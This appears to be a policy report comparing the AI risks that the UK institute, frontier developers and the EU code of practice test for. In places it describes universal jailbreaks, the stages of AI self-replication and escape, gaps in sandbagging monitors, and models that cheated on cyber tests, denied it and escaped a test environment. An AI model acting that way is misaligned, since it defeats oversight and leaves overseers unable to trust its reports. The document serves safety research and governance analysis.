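AISI has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. They cover experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Experts with doctorates or similar professional experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. Models first outperformed the biology experts in 2024, and by 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts'.

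The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions, called a protocol, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Graders scored the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential component was missing. The institute checked the scale by having some protocols carried out in a laboratory.

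This result is consistent with the 2026 trial by Active Site, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core laboratory work. A person can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. However, AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The most motivated people may also have used it most, and AISI has not published enough about those studies to show whether AI use or motivation explains the difference.

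AISI keeps some of its methods secret to prevent misuse, and its research agenda leaves out the details of dual-use science. Outsiders can see that AISI tests for the Report's biological and chemical risks, but they cannot check much of the evidence.

The institute also tests the safeguards that are supposed to stop models from giving such help. For two leading systems released six months apart, its experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. They needed 10 minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one. The improvement was uneven, because companies tend to protect better against biological misuse than against other harmful requests. The experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

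### Loss of control

For loss of control, AISI mostly tests abilities that an AI system would need to escape human oversight. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. The institute divides this into four stages:

1. The model obtains a copy of its own weights.
2. It obtains computing power, for example by passing a bank's identity checks and renting a server.
3. It copies itself to the new computer.
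4. It keeps running there without losing access.

The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on 11 tasks drawn from these stages. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded in over 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and staying in place. The tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would require the model to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. The institute concluded that models were still unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

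That conclusion dates from 2025, and the cyber results of late 2026 make it less reassuring. A model that can break into a well-defended network may be able to steal access to computers instead of renting them, although those results do not show that a model would try to do so.

The institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of earlier test runs for signs that models were hiding their abilities. The search found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose, although a few models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The monitor reads only what a model writes, so it would miss a model that underperformed on purpose without writing down its intention.

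In July 2026 the institute also found that most of the five models that had cheated on its cyber tests would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Cheating on a test is far from escaping human control, but false answers about it make a model's own account of its behaviour less useful as evidence.

The institute had given internet access to the agents that acted against real people and organisations that month, because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

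Loss of control has since become a priority for the whole UK government. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that, based on his conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had also asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

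The British government's institute could brief Burnham directly, so he did not need the Report for this. That makes the institute's influence on British policy easier to trace than the Report's. Burnham also wants to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards.

### Persuasion and emotional reliance

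The large persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues came from AISI. The researchers examined the effects of model size and of training designed to make models persuasive. The training had a bigger effect than size, and it let small models that anyone can download rival much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters to see whether such effects were reaching the public. In the week before the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look up election topics. In an experiment, people who researched political issues with AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and their belief in misinformation fell by almost the same amount.

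These findings are compatible. Someone trying to build a persuasive and misleading chatbot can probably do so, while an ordinary chatbot answering an ordinary question may do no harm. The institute notes that other studies have found that AI increases belief in misinformation, so the experiment is not conclusive. Together, the studies cover the Report's section on influence better than a test of persuasive ability alone would.

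The institute has also studied emotional reliance on AI, which the Report now discusses under human autonomy. In a survey of 2,028 people chosen to reflect the UK population, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Researchers then looked at an online forum for users of the companion app Character.AI. During one service outage, people posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep.

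The forum probably attracts the app's keenest users, so it cannot show how common such dependence is. The survey gives a better idea of how many people use AI in this way, but not of whether it harms them. AISI's randomised trials on the effects are better suited to that question.

This work was under way in 2025, before the 2026 Report gave human autonomy its own section. The institute's list of research areas refers to AI that could "reduce individual autonomy". The work is a good example of a testing body taking up a systemic risk, and it shows that an institute can go beyond model tests if it hires people who can run surveys and trials.

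### Access to the models

Institutes need access to the models to run these tests, and companies provide it voluntarily. In September 2026 there were reports that AISI would not get access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it would have been the second time within a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model.

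If there was a break with OpenAI, it was brief. According to Constantin, the institute spent four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before the public launch. But the reports suggest that an institute, whatever its priorities, may have to wait until a company's newest model is on sale before testing it for risks such as loss of control. Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluations.

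### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members. In its mission statement, the members called themselves technical organisations and said they were building on the Seoul Statement of Intent, the annex in which leaders had promised to promote scientific assessments such as the Report. The network and the Report therefore share a political origin, but the annex did not ask the institutes to test for the risks on the Report's list.

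The members have run three joint exercises:

- In the first, in late 2024, the UK, US and Singapore institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to add false statements when it answers from a text supplied by the user.
- In the second, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and also tried to get past the models' safeguards.
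- In the third, in 2025, they tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks.

The second exercise showed that the strength of safeguards can vary by language, and so can the reliability of an AI system that grades the replies. An institute working in Telugu therefore cannot assume that an automated grader that performs well in English will also perform well in Telugu. The Interim Report had already warned of weaker safeguards in some languages, so this exercise comes closest to following up on something in the Report.

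Still, nothing shows that the members took the idea from there. A network with members on five continents already has an obvious reason to test in many languages. Two of the subjects in the second exercise, privacy and intellectual property, were on the 2025 Report's list of systemic risks, but the exercise tested whether models would help someone violate privacy or intellectual property rights. The Report mainly covered how companies collect and use data on a large scale. The other subjects fit the Report's sections on reliability, crime and cyberattacks, but they would also be natural choices for any group that wanted to compare methods.

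The network has since made methods its main focus. Its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was announced on 8 December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK became the network's coordinator, and the members agreed to concentrate on the science of evaluation, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government gave the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as reasons.

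The new name also drops the word "safety", which the UK and US had already removed from their institutes' names. The change may have made it easier for governments with different views of AI risk to stay in the group, since they can agree on how to run a sound test without agreeing on which dangers matter most. The United States, which did not support the 2026 Report, is still a member.

In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, for outside organisations that test AI. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance's four topics: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and running and recording tests. None of these is a risk domain, so an evaluator could follow the guidance equally well when testing for bioweapons or for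 bias.

Three members also published papers on open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test complete AI systems in realistic conditions instead of testing only the underlying model. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to start from the decision a test is meant to inform and ask which results would change it.

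The French advice comes closest of the three to a rule for choosing what to test, and it would favour different tests in different countries. A government that can restrict a model's release might test for dangerous abilities first. A government that mainly buys AI systems from abroad might learn more from testing how reliably they work in its schools and hospitals, and in its own languages.

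## What do developers test, and does it match the Report?

Almost every developer with a published Frontier AI Safety Framework plans to test for cyberattacks and for help with biological or chemical weapons. Most also plan to test for something close to loss of control. Few plan to test for manipulation, and none plans to test for effects on jobs or human autonomy.

### Twelve frameworks and eight risks

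In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues list the risks that twelve developers cover in their frameworks. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Naver from South Korea. For each of the Report's eight risks, the table counts the developers whose lists name the risk or a clear example of it.

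| Risk in the 2026 Report | Developers that cover it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Cohere | 1 |
| Influence and manipulation | G42, Google, NVIDIA | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | All except Naver | 11 |
| Biological and chemical risks | All except Cohere | 11 |
| Reliability challenges | Cohere | 1 |
| Loss of control | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 9 |
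| Labour market impacts | None | 0 |
| Risks to human autonomy | None | 0 |

Some of these entries are generous. Anthropic listed cyber operations only as "under assessment". Cohere is counted under criminal activity because it names child sexual exploitation, under cyberattacks because it names malware, and under reliability because it names insecure code that a model writes for ordinary users. Naver may be undercounted. It gives biochemical weapons only as an example of misuse, so it may also test for cyberattacks.

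The count for loss of control depends most on interpretation. Only Naver and xAI use the term. Google covers misalignment, Magic covers models that copy and adapt themselves, and G42 and Microsoft cover systems that act autonomously. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI cover only automated AI research, in which AI is used to improve AI. The Report has no separate entry for automated AI research, but it is close to loss of control because the research could move faster than people can check the results. Without those three companies, the count falls from nine to six.

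Of the 36 matches in the table, 26 are for malicious use, ten are for malfunctions and none are for systemic risks. The frameworks therefore focus on malicious use much more than the Report does, since malicious use makes up half of the Report's list.

NVIDIA and Cohere also cover bias, which the Report has dropped. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere lists outputs that lead to illegal discrimination in ordinary use.

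### The commitments made in Seoul

Sixteen developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish a framework for their most capable models and to manage risks during development and deployment. All twelve developers in the table have signed, and Meta presented its first framework as a way of fulfilling the commitments.

The signatories' published frameworks show that they were free to choose which risks to cover. Magic covers AI systems that replicate themselves, while Cohere covers child sexual exploitation and leaves out biological weapons. Only cyberattacks appear in both frameworks, yet both companies have done what they promised. Bengio and colleagues found that developers also differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they run tests, and whether they would delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause its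 development.

Some developers had chosen which risks to cover before they signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's first policy dates from September 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit. Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and automated AI research. According to the second Key Update, more than half of the frameworks in existence by November 2025 had been announced that year, so the commitments probably led more companies to write them. But these companies could copy an existing list of risks.

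None of the twelve developers is Chinese, so the table doesn't cover companies such as DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own safety pledges in December 2024 through an industry alliance, which updated them in 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a separate risk management framework by Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026.

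### What four developers added and removed

The Report compares plans from 2025 or earlier, and four of the largest developers have since revised theirs. The newer documents are Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI also still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older and stricter plan for the most serious dangers.

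| Developer and version | Domains | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Dropped persuasion, moved nuclear weapons to a research list |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | New document, written to meet legal requirements |
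| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | The same four weapon types, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Has added manipulation and misalignment since 2024 |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Added loss of control |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Domains include chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems, automated research | Added misaligned AI systems |

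OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risk categories in April 2025, three months after the 2025 Report devoted a section to the manipulation of public opinion. The company argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations.

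Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about that revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI included manipulation again in a second framework, which it wrote to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This framework has a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework and covers, for example, a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI (2026) still describes the foundation of its approach as the Preparedness Framework, which it drew up for itself and which omits manipulation.

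OpenAI has not yet worked out how to assess manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to be more useful than tests beforehand, at least against influence operations. This is partly convincing, because no test of a model can reveal who will run a propaganda campaign with it. But the UK institute's large persuasion study showed that researchers can measure a model's effect on volunteers' opinions. A developer could use such a measurement to decide how closely to monitor a new model.

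Google moved in the opposite direction, from having no manipulation category in 2024 to having one by September 2025. A model meets the category's threshold if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations enough to cause severe harm. Google still calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strong security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

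### More attention to loss of control

Loss of control has become more prominent in all four companies' plans. Meta announced its new section on the risk as part of an effort to make protections keep pace with more capable models. Its definition is very close to the Report's and describes a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems and "cannot feasibly regain" it.

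OpenAI's definition of loss of control is broader. It includes a model evading its developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test, seems to meet this definition but does not meet the Report's. Two companies that both promise to test for loss of control may therefore be testing for different things.

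Anthropic is especially concerned that AI systems working inside AI companies might sabotage the training of their successors or manipulate the evidence about their own safety. It has a separate threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic set this threshold partly because very fast research in fields such as weapons and robotics could upset the global balance of power, a danger that has no entry in the Report.

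Google added an earlier warning level in April 2026. A model reaches it when it is good enough at understanding its surroundings and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally.

OpenAI split its former "model autonomy" category. It tracks self-improvement most closely, because an acceleration could be hard to notice and reverse. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research categories, for which it develops tests and descriptions of how the harm could happen. The list also includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. The Report treats sandbagging mainly as a difficulty in testing, and OpenAI plans to respond similarly, by working around it or assuming that the model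 is more capable than its score suggests.

### Nuclear weapons and scams

Some frameworks cover nuclear and radiological weapons, which have no section in the Report, though the difference is smaller in practice than the frameworks' wording suggests. Google still includes both. Meta lists them as an emerging area and argues that the main obstacle for a bomb-maker is getting the materials, which a chatbot cannot supply. OpenAI moved them to its research list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company cannot study the danger fully without government help. Its 2026 framework lists biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against the first two.

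Meta also included large-scale scams, under cybersecurity. In its scenario, an AI system runs thousands of realistic accounts, wins victims' trust over long conversations and launders the money, with little human help. The Report covers such fraud under AI-generated content and criminal activity. Most other developers leave scams out. Meta may have included them because scammers look for victims on its platforms, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

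If the other eight frameworks have not changed since the Report's comparison, these additions raise the count for criminal activity from one to two, for manipulation from three to four, and for loss of control from nine to ten. Labour markets and human autonomy remain at zero. Meta comes close to human autonomy in an exploratory scenario in which staff rely on AI to supervise other AI for so long that they lose the skill to do it themselves. But that scenario is about whether people can still correct a faulty system, while the Report's category covers everyone's ability to think and choose.

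### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

A test is more useful if a bad result has consequences. The companies have loosened some of their rules about these consequences while adding new domains.

Under its first framework, Meta had to stop developing a model at the critical level and could not release one at the high level. The 2026 version lets Meta continue in both cases if it has shown that the safeguards in place reduce the risk enough. Meta also widened the high level, which used to cover only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and now includes those that would contribute substantially to one. More models may therefore need safeguards, but fewer test results lead to an outright halt.

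According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

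OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to find that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep stronger safeguards than the rival. Google considers what other companies' models can already do when it judges whether a release adds danger.

These rules have a sound basis in marginal risk, but they make a test result less decisive. If a company tests for biological weapons and gets a worrying result, its response may depend on its competitors.

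### The sources that developers name

None of these companies acknowledges the Report as an influence. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI names the safety laws of the places where it operates, METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and two general standards for managing AI risk. Google refers to UK government guidance, work by METR and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), and the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta does not cite the Report in its framework. Anthropic (2026) attributes its rewritten policy to what it learned from more than two years of using the old one.

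Developers borrow openly from one another. OpenAI says Meta's first framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing risks, and the two companies' criteria are nearly the same. This borrowing could explain much of the similarity between the frameworks.

The missing citations are only weak evidence that the Report had no effect. All four companies reviewed the draft of the 2026 edition, so their staff knew its contents and could have used its ideas without citing it. But the companies cite other outside work, including guidance from the government that commissioned the Report, so a general habit of not citing others is a less likely explanation for the omission.

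### From risk domains to actual tests

Developers usually publish the results of pre-release tests in a system card or model card, which also describes the model's training and limits. Their safety frameworks differ in how much they specify about these tests in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's framework because it "doesn't really say anything" about the evaluations, so readers have to look at the system cards, and judges the tests there to be mixed in quality.

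OpenAI describes its general testing method. It runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, using a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It can then commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. For biological weapons, its tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, but the framework does not set a passing score for any of them.

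Meta goes into more detail, and its tests can be sorted by the Report's risks. The company treats some of its numbers as examples that it may revise.

| Risk in the 2026 Report | What Meta plans to test |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Simple hacking puzzles, then attacks on realistic networks and searches for serious flaws in widely used software |
| Biological and chemical risks | Knowledge compared with that of experts, and how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests |
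| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Abilities that would remove the main obstacles to large-scale scams |
| Loss of control | Long software tasks, changes in behaviour under testing, hidden side tasks, deception |
| Reliability challenges | Partly, through checks of honesty and of whether the model follows instructions |
| Influence and manipulation | No separate domain |
| Labour market impacts | None |
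| Risks to human autonomy | None, apart from the exploratory scenario about human supervisors |

Meta's cyber tests have two stages. In the first, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each simple puzzle. A model that succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category counts as moderate risk or lower, and testing can stop there. A model that reaches 75% in any category must then face realistic challenges, and Meta treats it as high risk until it has the results. Meta confirms that rating if, for example, the model takes over a simulated company network without setting off alarms. Models had solved the UK institute's hardest simulated network by late 2026, so the second stage is likely to matter most for new models.

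For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of the safeguards it would accept. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a standard set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get round its safeguards. The second figure is low, since a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers up to 60% of the time. Meta says it may demand more from a model that is more capable or more widely available.

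To assess the risk of loss of control, testers first check whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can pursue a second goal alongside its assigned task without doing the assigned task noticeably worse. If it can, they check whether it recognises a monitoring system and gets past it unnoticed. They also measure how the model tends to behave. Meta's examples of acceptable results are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. These limits are loose for a danger that Meta calls catastrophic, although they are only one part of its assessment.

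Anthropic has chosen not to specify its tests so precisely, saying AI is developing too fast to give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes risk reports that cover a model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and it aims to have outside experts review the reports. This approach makes it simpler to replace a test that has become too easy, but outsiders cannot tell beforehand which result should count as a failure.

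Companies also study risks that their frameworks leave out. OpenAI continues to research persuasion, emotional wellbeing and bias in its products, and Anthropic has a research programme on AI's effects on society. The zeros in the tables mean only that no framework sets a level of harm to jobs or human autonomy at which the developer has to act.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers do what their frameworks require. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standardised audits. They also cite a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments better than others. The list of domains in a company's framework is therefore better evidence of what the company considers important than of how thoroughly it tests.

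### Why developers concentrate on catastrophes

Developers leave most of the Report's other risks out on purpose. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the AI system to cause the harm.
- Tests can measure the abilities that would lead to it.
- The harm would be severe.
- It would be new, meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without advanced AI.
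- It would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta uses four of these and builds the demand for measurement into the first, by requiring a scenario that testers can simulate.

By definition, most systemic risks do not meet the criteria. Job losses would probably be spread over months or years, and governments could soften them with benefits or retraining. The long-term effect of AI companions on loneliness is hard to measure before release. Both could affect far more people than a cyberattack, but scale is only one of the criteria. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually and says it deals with them through other processes.

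The strict criteria have advantages, because a company's senior staff can give only so many dangers their full attention, and a plan with a few clear triggers is easier to follow than one that covers every possible harm. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the narrower list as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Google DeepMind (2025) also wants to address risks in proportion to their severity, and Anthropic keeps its policy short to keep it from becoming a list of every obligation the company has.

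Bengio and colleagues point out that because the frameworks concentrate on a few domains, they give less emphasis to "some prominent risks", such as unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. Such images already hurt many people, but each case falls far below a threshold of thousands of deaths. The criticism about surveillance also applies to the Report, which has no separate entry for surveillance.

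The criteria also leave more room for judgement than they seem to. Meta and OpenAI share most of them, but only Meta has a separate scenario for mass scams. Meta also worries that supervisors could slowly lose their skills, a gradual harm that might become impossible to reverse. If that harm can be a candidate for the framework, a lasting loss of skill among doctors or students might be one too.

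Developers have good reason to reserve their strongest measures, such as halting development, for catastrophes, but less reason to set no thresholds at all for lesser harms. NVIDIA and Cohere have shown that a framework can cover the risk of discrimination, and Cohere judges a harm by how likely and severe it is in the setting where a customer uses the model. A bank that screens loan applications with AI could learn more from Cohere's approach than from a test of whether the model can help make a virus.

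## Do laws, codes and research plans use the Report's categories?

The EU's code of practice for AI developers has the closest documented link to the Report. A 2024 draft of the code cites the Interim Report as an example of the frameworks its drafters considered when choosing risks. The list in the final code refers only to "international approaches". A 2025 policy report for California sorts risks much as the Report does, but neither the California law that followed nor the EU code uses the Report's three categories.

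### Who has to follow the EU code

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, as the EU defines the term. The code explains how a company can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act in some other way.

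The drafters were independent experts appointed by the European Commission. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

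### How the drafters chose the risks

The first draft already covered cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control and large-scale disinformation, according to AI News' *EU introduces draft regulatory guidance for AI models*. The drafters explained their choices a little later. In December 2024, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed the considerations behind the selection. Some concerned the harm itself, such as how quickly it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Three were practical:

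- Major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk.
- Developers can assess it in a meaningful way, with methods that exist or that someone could reasonably develop.
- Earlier work has shown that at least some aspects of it can be assessed.

The Interim Report was one of four examples under the first point. The others were the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI, and an OECD paper.

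The drafters therefore used the Interim Report to check that a risk was widely recognised. That check alone cannot explain the list, because all thirteen risks in the Interim Report, including job losses and copyright infringement, would arguably have passed it. The drafters selected only five: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, discrimination and loss of human oversight. The other two practical considerations favour risks that a developer can test for, which helps explain why the list omits job losses.

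The draft's list of weapons also suggests another source. The draft covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the Interim Report in practice covered only biological ones. All four appear in Recital 110 of the AI Act, an introductory passage that Uuk and colleagues quote in full. The recital lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including misuse, problems of control, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

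The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the Interim Report came out. Much of the recital's wording matches the Hiroshima code, which the G7 published in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. The categories thus seem to have passed mainly from the G7 to the Act and then to the EU code of practice, with the Report as supporting evidence.

The table compares the Interim Report and the recital with the later versions of the code.

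| Risk | Interim Report | Recital 110 | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biology only, in practice | Yes | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Yes | Disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
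| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Compulsory, as loss of human oversight | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Compulsory | Optional | Companies must consider it |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Companies must consider it | Optional | Companies must consider it |

The Report could also have influenced the code through people who worked on both. Bengio chaired the code's working group on technical safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists among its contributors Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of the same group, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on governance. However, a separate group under Matthias Samwald was responsible for risk assessment.

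The UK safety institute also had a direct connection to the code. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair in Bengio's group, co-founded the institute, and Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair in Samwald's group, worked there early on, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. So the institute's views on what to test could have reached the drafters without passing through the Report.

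### Loss of control: from the Report to a duty to test

Loss of control appears at every stage, starting with a section under malfunctions in the Interim Report. Seven months later, the second draft of the code cited the Interim Report and listed "loss of human oversight", which included models that evade supervision and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The final list, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), includes "loss of control", which it defines as the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

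This definition, like the UN panel's, is broader than the Report's, so a company may have to test for failures that fall outside the Report's definition of loss of control.

For each model that the rules cover, a company that has signed the code must then take these steps before release:

1. It includes loss of control among the model's systemic risks, whether or not it thinks the danger is serious.
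2. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.
3. It runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by underperforming on purpose.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
5. It compares the results with measurable risk levels, at least one of which the model must not have reached, and leaves a safety margin.
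6. If the risk is unacceptable, it holds the model back, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. The report contains the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months.

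These rules are much stricter than any request the Report could include, but companies still have some freedom in how they interpret them. Evaluations must cover a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a company may define its risk levels by capabilities alone. It could therefore focus on whether a model can escape supervision and do less work on whether it tends to try, which is harder to test.

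The Report's part in creating this duty is uncertain. Lawmakers had written problems of control into the recital before the first edition existed, and the final list cites the recital. The citation in the second draft shows that the drafters knew the Interim Report and thought it supported their choice, but they might have included loss of control without it.

### Discrimination: where the trail breaks

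Discrimination started in the same position. The Interim Report had a section on bias, the recital named the risk, and the second draft made "large-scale, illegal discrimination" one of the risks developers had to assess. The drafters worried, for example, that developers might build many products on one biased model and pass its faults on to all of them.

In January 2025 Bengio strengthened the case for keeping discrimination on the Code's compulsory list by naming bias among the well-established harms in the 2025 Report. Two months later, after receiving 336 submissions on the second draft, the drafters removed discrimination from the list (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act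 explicitly mentions both discrimination and harm to privacy, yet neither was among the selected risks.

Opponents of the change then cited the Report to support their case. In late March, 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories told the European Commission in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the draft was "diverging from international consensus", and quoted the 2025 Report's list of established harms. They went too far in also claiming that the Report recommends methods to address those harms. Its writers describe technical methods but are not allowed to recommend policies.

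The signatories also replied to three arguments for the shorter list:

- The drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories answered that almost none of those frameworks seriously address human rights or child sexual abuse material.
- Risks to rights arise mostly in finished products, so the companies that build the products should deal with them. The signatories argued that training and fine-tuning also create such risks, and that the Act holds model developers responsible for them regardless of anyone else's duties.
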